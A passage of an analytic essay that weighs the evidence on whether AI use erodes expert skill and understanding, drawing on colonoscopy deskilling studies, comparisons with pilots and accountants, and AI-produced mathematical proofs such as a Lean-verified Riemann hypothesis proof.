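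Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where people practise and compete for ratings. The data don't show who used AI, so he looked for possible signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, programmers who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

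That result applied to programmers who had not reached the finals of two elite contests that ban AI. Among those who had, Yao found no significant link between the pattern and rating gains. In one of the contests, newer competitors whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern tended to score higher, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. His explanation is that qualifying rounds without AI filter out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use it to practise better.

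This is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. People would also succeed more often on their first attempt if they chose easier problems or thought for longer before submitting. Practice habits changed in the years when AI coding tools arrived, but the timing didn't closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The loss of 18 points is also small, and ratings compare programmers with each other, so they can't show whether everyone got better or worse.

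Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players. Someone playing against a chess computer still has to find every move, whereas a coding assistant can do the programmer's work for them.

In the longest experiment on practising professionals that Yao describes, patent lawyers worked with or without AI for three months. AI improved the drafts they wrote with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Compared with juniors who had not used AI, more of those who had used it did well and more did badly. The researchers think some juniors had used AI to learn faster, while others had used it instead of learning. The senior lawyers may have gained because they already knew enough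 to judge a draft's strengths and weaknesses, so they could learn from each one.

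## Do experts lose skills they already have?

To find out whether experts have lost a skill, researchers need to compare the experts' unaided performance before and after they used AI. Endoscopists are among the few experts with suitable records, because hospitals already track how often they find growths in the bowel.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI systems can now analyse the live video and mark anything that looks like a growth.

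### Two studies of colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 19 endoscopists, who had almost 28 years' experience on average and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their four centres installed an AI system in late 2021 for a trial. From then on, the system switched on automatically for some days and off for others.

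Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures from the three months before the system arrived with procedures from days without AI in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill in Norway. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. When the study began, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more.

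| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure to it | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The odds ratio is the doctors' odds of finding something without AI after they had used it, divided by the same odds before. A ratio of 1 means no change, and the brackets give the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

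The Norwegian range for experienced doctors includes both no change and a sizeable loss. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Norwegian and Polish ranges overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a loss of roughly two to five percentage points would fit both studies. The gap between the two estimates could also be due to chance. A rough calculation suggests that if AI had exactly the same effect in both countries, studies of this size would differ by at least this much about one time in 14.

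The inexperienced Norwegian doctors seem to have kept almost none of their gain, since their odds ratio, which accounts for which doctor did each procedure, is almost exactly 1. Their overall detection rate did rise from 31.9% at the start to 36.3% at the end, but three of the doctors with lower rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so the doctors who had always found more polyps did a larger share of the procedures.

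### Why the results might differ

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right, because a habit of relying on the AI's marks might carry over to days without AI but fade once doctors stop using it altogether.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, counts against that explanation. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023 at a Yokohama hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The doctors worked in both kinds of room, so they too kept using AI while the researchers measured their work without it. Their detection rates without AI did not decline, and they improved among doctors who had started with high rates.

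However, doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons, such as ordinary experience, and this could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI. The hospital had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it could not rule this out. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Yokohama team reports no evidence of deskilling but says that the studies so far differ too much in length, participants and method for firm conclusions.

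The Polish and Norwegian teams also measured different things. An adenoma of 3 mm counted in Poland but not in Norway. If doctors who get used to AI start missing mainly the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure would not show it. The Polish data fit this, because the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same, at 0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after. But these numbers are too small to rule out a change.

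The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little chance to become dependent on AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. Some found the AI's sound signal disturbing. A doctor who ignores the AI's marks has to keep searching for polyps as before.

The mix of patients also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres gave the vacated appointments to people on the waiting list. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the doctors may have found less because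 they were busier or more tired. Total workload may have grown less than the number of procedures in the study, which leaves out the screening appointments that the new patients replaced. The new patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas, in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. The reason for the colonoscopy was missing from more than a third of the records.

The detection rate on AI days is another reason for caution. In randomised trials, AI has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average, so the Polish doctors might have been expected to reach about 36% with it. They reached 25.3%, which was below their rate without AI a few months earlier. Different patients or a tighter schedule could explain why detection was lower than expected on days both with and without AI. The results could also mean that the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas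 and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

Budzyń and colleagues favour the second reading. They conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials will overstate AI's benefit, because they usually compare the same doctors with and without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this conclusion is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI. She also notes that the Polish team had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Doctors who rush this step will find fewer adenomas, however skilled they are.

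The mix of Norwegian patients changed too. In the last phase, the experienced doctors saw fewer patients who came for a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, a group in which they found polyps about half the time. I estimate from the published figures that changes in why patients came could explain about half of the small fall from 28.3% to 27.2%.

Finally, both results depend on very few doctors. In Poland, the five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for about four points of the six-point overall drop. Nobody has a good explanation for this, and with so few doctors it may be chance. Of the six experienced Norwegians, three got worse and three got better. One fell from 36% to 28%, and another rose from 14% to 28%. Both teams' statistical models account for differences in how much doctors usually find, but apparently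 not for differences in how AI affects them, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the ranges in the table.

In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues call it hypothesis-generating, which seems right. The Polish result is a good reason to look for skill loss, but the Norwegian and Japanese results cast doubt on whether such loss is large or universal.

Evidence from other specialities is even thinner. Sánchez searched for studies across medicine in the summer of 2026, and the Polish study is the only one in his review that measured how well doctors performed without AI after using it routinely. The mammography experiments he describes measured overreliance, so they can't show whether radiologists who have used AI for years read scans worse without it. Pathology seems to have no comparable study either.

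### Lost ability and lowered vigilance

If the fall in Poland was real and AI caused it, the doctors might have lost some of their ability to recognise an adenoma, so that they would miss it even when searching as carefully as they could. Or they might have kept the ability and searched less carefully. The detection rate and the harm to a patient whose adenoma the doctor misses are the same in both cases. But only lost ability is deskilling in the strict sense, and the remedies differ. A doctor who has lost the ability needs practice, while one who has become less vigilant may only need to know that their results have got worse.

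Several things suggest that the doctors lost vigilance rather than skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may just have changed their habits. Skills also fade when people stop using them, and these doctors were still using theirs regularly. They did 648 of the procedures in the second period without AI, compared with 795 in the first, and the 648 exclude the first 100 procedures at each centre.

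Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. This would be a change in effort more than in ability. They cite an experiment by Joel Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was also looking for polyps. In another experiment they cite, readers of mammograms detected less when they expected help from a computer. The Polish doctors knew that the AI was off, and neither experiment shows that people keep searching less in that situation.

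Detection rates can also change within a day, which is too fast for a change in skill to be the cause. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports on 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate was about 40% all day. The researchers were testing whether repeated alerts tire doctors out, which is one possible explanation for the drop.

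Ability and vigilance can be hard to separate. Scanning a fold of bowel systematically takes effort, but doctors also learn to do it through practice. If a doctor lets the AI do this for several years, a lapse in attention could become a loss of skill.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably does one part of a job, people practise that part less and focus more on others. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills people need if the tool is missing or wrong. This is a fair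 point about what to want from doctors, but the Polish data offer little support for it as an explanation of the results. The doctors found fewer adenomas, and none of the published measures clearly improved. The researchers did not measure how much of the lining the doctors exposed, so they could have missed an improvement there.

An experiment could distinguish lost ability from lowered vigilance by measuring doctors both at their best and in routine work. Researchers would randomly assign some endoscopists to use AI for a year and others to work without it. Before and after that year, everyone would take a demanding test on recorded videos, with no AI and a strong reason to do well. The researchers would also record each doctor's results, eye movements, and time taken in routine procedures without AI. If the AI group got worse only in routine work, they would have lost vigilance, but if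 they also got worse on the test, they would probably have lost ability.

How quickly the doctors recover would be another clue. Those who have merely stopped looking carefully should improve within days of seeing their own figures, while those who have lost the ability should need longer and improve mainly by practising.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. This would control for differences in skill between doctors, and a comparison group would account for events like the suspended screening programme. But a crossover trial works well only if the effect of the first period wears off before the second begins. If AI causes lasting skill loss, doctors who use it first will carry that loss into the period without it, so separate groups would be safer.

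### Accountants and pilots

The colonoscopy studies cover months or a few years, and most of the doctors kept working without AI for much of that time. People who used older automation for longer give a better idea of what can happen to a skill when it goes completely unused.

In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated accounting system that did not use AI. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, when the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to deskilling in the strict sense than anything in the Polish data. Low vigilance can't explain it, because the accountants could not do the tasks even when they needed to.

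The evidence on the accountants comes from a case study, without test scores from before the system arrived. It can show that such a loss happens, but not how often or how quickly it happens, or how much the accountants knew to begin with. An accountant who joined after the software was introduced would never have learned the tasks in the first place.

The epidemiologist would be in a similar position if she delegated all the code for her survival analyses to AI. Unlike an endoscopist who has AI only on certain days, she would never practice writing it herself.

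Airline pilots are a useful comparison because autopilots take over some of both the physical and mental parts of their job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

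Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they stay engaged in supervising the automation. This is plausible, but a correlation among 16 people can't establish it. Pilots who are weaker at navigation may find the automation harder to follow, and so lose interest.

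Like Rinta-Kahila's study, the experiment had no measurements from earlier in the participants' careers, so some pilots may never have been very good at navigating without a map. Not everyone agrees that manual skills survive, either. Budzyń and colleagues cite a later study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann as evidence that too much automation weakens pilots' manual flying skills.

Even so, Casner's result matters for people who work with language models, because writing and analysis involve almost no physical skill. Typing the commands for a familiar analysis might be like flying by hand, while knowing what has to come next and noticing that a result can't be right would be like navigating. If the pilots are a guide, an expert could pass a quick check of the routine steps and still have lost some of the judgement behind them.

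Experts don't always get worse, though. The senior patent lawyers who had used AI for three months did better without it than those who hadn't, perhaps because they had read its drafts critically. The accountants' software, by contrast, seems to have done the work without involving them.

### Whether experts notice

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of the American doctors surveyed, 70% of nurses and 68% of patients said they were concerned about deskilling. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical information and AI tools. The survey measured only concern and did not test the doctors' or nurses' skills, and the patients were presumably not describing a loss of their own skills. News coverage has nevertheless sometimes reported these figures alongside the Polish study, as though each supported the other.

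The survey also defined "deskilling" broadly, combining overreliance on AI with declining skills and a weaker ability to spot errors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*. A nurse who worries that colleagues accept AI advice too readily could therefore answer yes without believing that anyone has lost a skill.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a larger survey of 1,692 doctors, found that 88% were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*, 70% worried about today's medical students and junior doctors, but only 28% worried about themselves. Among doctors early in their careers, 35% worried about themselves.

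These doctors may be right. Half of them had practised for at least 20 years, and skills used for that long may be harder to lose, while students may never acquire them. But people also tend to think that a risk applies to others more than to themselves, and the survey can't show which explanation is correct. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 73% of clinicians felt at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without looking it up. That figure is equally hard to interpret, because nobody checked whether they could.

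Nobody seems to have measured whether experts notice their own decline when they use AI. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI assistance could speed up skill loss without people being aware of it, but they were predicting this from research on automation and learning. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study of an accounting firm by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes how workers and managers may both fail to recognise that skills are fading while the software keeps producing good results.

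Doctors would probably miss a decline like the one in Poland because each does too few procedures to see it in their own results. The average doctor in that study did about 42 procedures in the period before AI. That doctor would find adenomas in about 12 patients at the earlier detection rate and in nine or ten at the later rate, but chance alone often changes the count by three. To detect the decline reliably, a doctor would need results from roughly 800 procedures before it and another 800 after. A missed adenoma also gives no sign at the time, since the patient's result looks normal.

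Other experts may notice more easily that they have lost a skill. An accountant who can't complete a task knows it at once, but an expert who can no longer spot errors gets no such warning.

Researchers could measure awareness directly by asking doctors to estimate their unaided detection rate before and after a period with AI, then comparing the estimated change with the change in their records. The Polish and Norwegian teams had the records, but neither reports asking the doctors how they thought they had done.

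## What is missing when AI produces a correct result that nobody can explain?

The epidemiologist could not answer the student, but many biostatisticians could have. In 2026, AI systems began to produce mathematical results that even specialists could not fully explain. Mathematics shows most clearly what such results lack, because a computer can settle whether a proof is correct without anyone understanding it.

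A computer can check a proof only if a person or an AI system has written it in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms. The kernel accepts any valid proof, however clumsy, even if nobody has read it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that a certain function equals zero only at points on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If true, the conjecture limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number x, and the conjecture implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000, which is less than the square root of a trillion, a million.

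On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof would also settle the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers related functions that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... Alpöge published it only as about 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

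The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted it. The document left the explanation of the proof's new ideas to later work.

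Mathematicians gained a great deal at that moment, because many results they had proved by assuming the hypothesis or its generalised form no longer need that assumption. One concerns a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. The test repeats a calculation with different starting values. If the generalised hypothesis is true, a 100-digit number that isn't prime must fail for at least one starting value below about 106,000, so a number that passes for all of them is prime. Anyone can now rely on that guarantee without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

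Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, ask what else the community had gained. Mathematicians could state publicly why they accepted the theorem, but they could not yet explain why the argument works, which of its ideas matter, or where else those ideas might lead. If people show understanding by explaining, predicting, spotting errors and handling new cases, the computers had dealt with the errors, and mathematicians still had most of the rest to do.

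It would be an exaggeration to say that nobody could explain anything. Alpöge had supplied some of the central ideas, though Claude did much of the later work in areas where he was not an expert. An early illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), describes the argument in three steps:

1. A certain sum over the primes stays below a bound on some very long stretches of numbers.
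2. If Riemann's function had a zero to the right of the line, the zero would leave a trace in the sum that the bound rules out.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

Mathematicians understand the last two steps well. The hard part is proving the bound, which for a sum of length x takes a chain of about √x constructions called theta lifts.

### Knowledge, understanding, making sense and figuring out

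Hadari and Koberda distinguish four things that mathematicians do, including knowledge and understanding. *Knowledge* is the stock of available results and their supporting arguments. *Understanding* is a grasp of how a body of ideas fits together that is clear enough for people to question it.

*Making sense* means fitting new results into the rest of mathematics, which may have to change. When Lobachevsky and Bolyai discovered a geometry in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines fails, mathematicians had to revise their idea of what geometry is. *Figuring out* means finding the concepts and questions that turn a confusing situation into one that people can investigate. Robert Langlands did this in a seventeen-page handwritten letter to André Weil, which started a research programme that continues today.

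The Riemann proof added to knowledge within a day, but making sense of it may take years. Some of the figuring out happened before the proof, when Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simpler setting. So the four don't have to happen in order, and Hadari and Koberda don't rank them. People can also understand something that makes no wider sense, such as a formal game with arbitrary rules.

### More than 700 manuscripts

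On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems, many of them previously unsolved. According to Torres, most of the results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude for months. In response, mathematicians held seminars, wrote expositions and tried to generalise the results, but the manuscripts arrived much faster than anyone could absorb them.

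A mathematical paper used to be evidence that its author understood the subject, though people could also produce a correct paper by carefully manipulating symbols without that understanding. Hadari and Koberda point out that even a sophisticated explanation no longer shows that the person who submitted it understands it. An editor who wants to find out now has to ask the author.

The October manuscripts may also be more likely than the Riemann proof to create an illusion of understanding. Many of them contain fluent explanations, which may lead people to overrate how much they have understood. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody can skim and feel they have grasped, so mathematicians knew they did not understand it. No experiment has tested whether fluent explanations mislead mathematicians in this way.

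A written explanation may not describe the proof that the computer checked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with a written proof and a computer-checked version in Lean. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two do not correspond. A mathematician could therefore understand the whole written proof without knowing how the verified one works.

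### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis quotes William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982 for his work in geometry: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Thurston's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers. He thought it mattered little whether the theorem was true, but a great deal that people had developed new mathematics while trying to prove it.

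Mathematicians nevertheless give jobs and prizes mainly for theorems. Bessis explains that hardly anyone could prove a famous conjecture without inventing new concepts, so a proof was good evidence that its author had done so. He considers two definitions in an old preprint the best part of his own work, but he made his reputation by using one of them to solve a classical conjecture. If AI can prove a theorem without producing concepts that people can use, a proof becomes weaker evidence of such concepts. Earlier in 2026, Bessis imagined an AI laboratory announcing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he did not expect exactly that to happen.

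Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. They call a proof correct if people could translate it into a formal system. Its value is whatever makes it useful in mathematical practice, which includes more than justifying the theorem.

Correctness might not be sufficient, as a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav illustrates. An oracle tells mathematicians whether any statement is true or false. They no longer need proofs to settle questions, so they stop looking for them, but that search is how they invent most of their methods and concepts. A correct proof that nobody can learn from has the same drawback.

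A proof might not need to be correct to be useful to other mathematicians. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later, but he used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken also built on Kempe's ideas when they proved the four-colour theorem in 1976.

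This part of the argument depends on the broad meaning of "value". Kempe's proof was fruitful, but it did not establish that four colours are enough. Weatherall and Wolfson also conclude that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. That seems too strong, because the certified Riemann proof removed the assumption behind Miller's test before anyone could explain the proof.

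That example supports the view that truths are worth having whether or not anyone understands them. Some truths may have no proof simple enough for a person to grasp, and refusing to accept them would not improve anyone's understanding. But unusually many other results depend on the Riemann hypothesis. Few people need the bare answer to most open problems, so most of the benefit of solving them comes from what mathematicians learn.

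### Understanding a proof afterwards

Many mathematicians expect understanding to follow once a proof exists. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* describes a talk in which the mathematician Terence Tao divided work on a proof into generation, verification and *digestion*. During digestion, which Tao called "subjective and human-paced", people simplify the argument, connect it to other work and learn to teach it. AI has sped up generation and verification much more than digestion, so proofs may pile up faster than people can digest them.

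Tao imagined a problem that AI had solved and a computer had verified, but on which no expert could give a talk or answer questions. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes the opposite case. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked with Alpöge and AI on the equations of fluid flow, explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

On the day the Riemann proof appeared, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. He put a proof about ideal fluids first because its authors had written it for human readers. A Navier–Stokes proof came second, with a clear strategy but a write-up that needed more work. The Riemann proof came last, although he noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

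#### The Jacobian conjecture

A result from July 2026 shows all three stages on a smaller scale. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into a new list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) can be undone by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. A polynomial map can be undone near any point where a quantity called the Jacobian determinant isn't zero. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

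Functions that aren't polynomials can fail in this way. The exponential function on the complex numbers can be undone near every point, but it sends both 0 and 2πi to 1. Someone who knows only that the result was 1 can't tell which number it came from. The conjecture implied that no polynomial map with a constant nonzero determinant could send two different points to the same point.

On 20 July, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map in three variables that he had found using Anthropic's Fable model. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the announcement as a casual post on X. Verification took less than a day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, and a Lean check appeared the same day. A person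 can also check it by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

A day later, Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. He also explained how the determinant relates to undoing a map locally. This makes it easier to see the surprising part of the counterexample, that a polynomial map can do what the exponential function does.

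In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that account for which products of variables appear in the map, but they could not explain the numbers that multiply those products. So even a short proof can be hard to understand. A student could check every step of this one and still have no idea how anyone would think of it, as with Diophantus's identity about sums of squares.

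#### Whether understanding will keep up

Work on making the Riemann proof easier to understand began quickly. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, drafted by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them. Three days later Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also posted a "readable" edition about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest version isn't the easiest to follow.

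AI helped with all of this, which supports the view that it may be the best tool for explaining what it produces. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude and two other AI systems. A month earlier, Tao (2026) had invited people to try using AI to improve human understanding of mathematics instead of replacing it, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*. Nobody has yet tested how much readers of such guides understand. But Rubinstein's guide lists what it leaves unproved, so readers know where their understanding must stop.

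Mathematicians may still lack the time or the incentive to digest most results. Bessis describes how the company Math Inc used AI to produce 200,000 lines of Lean code that verify Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres. Volunteers had spent years on a version that other mathematicians could reuse, but after the company's announcement they would have got little credit for turning its code into something people could learn from. In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026) proposes paying mathematicians to study important machine-made proofs and produce explanations instead of new theorems.

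Gamburd is more pessimistic and expects AI to produce proofs too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime, because training rewards proofs that pass a proof checker, whether or not a human reader can follow them. The shortened Riemann proof is some evidence against this, since a very long first version may contain a much shorter argument. Even so, 76,000 lines is far more than most people will ever read.

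### Do AI systems prove things differently?

AI proofs might also be harder to understand because of how they are built. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three AI models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could use only Euclid's definitions, his axioms and the earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

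The researchers compared which earlier results each proof cited. To score the similarity of two proofs, they divided the number of results cited in both by the number cited in either. If Euclid cites A, B and C and the AI cites B, C, D and E, they share two out of five, so the similarity is 0.4. Proofs from the three Opus runs had an average similarity of about 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with Euclid's.

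About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Euclid's. About half of the AI's extra citations were to results that Euclid's proof used indirectly, through a later theorem. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 375 to 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 in the standard English translation.

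A proof could be harder to understand if it rebuilds a well-known theorem from definitions instead of citing it. Readers can treat a cited theorem as one familiar step, but they have to recognise the rebuilt reasoning for themselves.

The experiment doesn't show that AI proofs are harder to follow, though, because nobody tested readers. The comparison also partly reflects different citation habits, since the researchers told the models to list everything they used, while Euclid leaves many definitions unmentioned. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's route with more or less detail, and only 27% took a different one. Fable took a different route in 7% of its proofs and GPT-6 Astra in 35%, so any shared style is stronger in some models than in others. Euclid is also a single author, and two modern mathematicians proving the same propositions might differ from him, and from each other,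 just as much.

### Science without a proof checker

In the empirical sciences, people often can't establish that a result is correct without understanding how it was produced. The epidemiologist could test her code on simulated data, but no program could confirm that her real data include everything that influenced the doctors' choice of dose. If doctors also considered how frail patients looked but didn't record it, the weights would not remove the bias. To notice this, someone has to know that the method relies on complete records and know enough about clinics to doubt that the records are complete.

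The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett made the best-known argument on this question in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They considered proposals to use AI throughout research, including to survey the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data and review papers. They warned that science might "produce more but understand less", because AI could encourage three illusions.

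One illusion of understanding is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil found when they asked people to explain how things like zippers work. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to mistake an AI system's knowledge for their own, as people do with the knowledge of those around them. They think this is especially likely if a model predicts well and its users mistake accurate prediction for explanation. Experiments on internet searches make this plausible, but the participants were not scientists working on their own research.

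The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is researchers' belief that they are considering every hypothesis worth testing, when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. If psychologists replaced volunteers with a language model that answers questionnaires, they could test thousands of ideas about what people say, but very few about how people move or how a friendship changes over ten years. Journals might then fill up with results about what people say, and the field might seem to be studying a wider range of questions than before.

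The *illusion of objectivity* is the mistaken belief that an AI system has no point of view or represents every point of view. Its output depends on the data and choices used to build it. A model trained mostly on English-language text might give questionnaire answers that match those of some groups but not others. If researchers would question a colleague's choice of participants but not the model's training data, the bias is more likely to go uncorrected.

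Messeri and Crockett based these warnings on earlier research and did not measure how often scientists who use AI have the illusions. Wrong advice misled physicians about as much when researchers said it came from a human expert as when they said it came from AI, which is some evidence against an illusion of objectivity. A narrower range of research also doesn't prove an illusion of breadth, since scientists may know that they are choosing the questions AI makes easy.

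Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, share some of these worries. They suggest that AI may draw astronomers towards whatever it makes easy, and that astronomers who leave problem-solving to AI might lose the expertise they need to find new problems. But they are more hopeful about opaque models. Twenty years ago, some astronomers thought that colleagues who relied on computer simulations weren't doing real theory. Most now accept simulations, having learned when to trust them and how to check them against observations.

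Ting and colleagues think AI could follow the same path if scientists regard understanding as a practical skill that comes in degrees. On this view, astronomers may understand galaxies better by using a model whose workings they can't see, if it helps them describe galaxies and communicate and check their findings.

The comparison with simulations is limited, because astronomers choose the physics that goes into a simulation and can switch off exploding stars to see how the simulated galaxies change. A model trained on images of galaxies may predict their ages just as well without containing anything that corresponds to an exploding star. Astronomers can still change the images and watch the predictions change, but this may reveal only which features the model uses, not what made the galaxies look that way.

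## Why does missing understanding matter for teaching, explanation and supervision?

Researchers can use a result they don't understand as long as someone has checked it. Teaching a result without understanding it is harder, because learners ask questions. The epidemiologist's analysis was sound, and nobody noticed the gap in her understanding until she had to explain the method.

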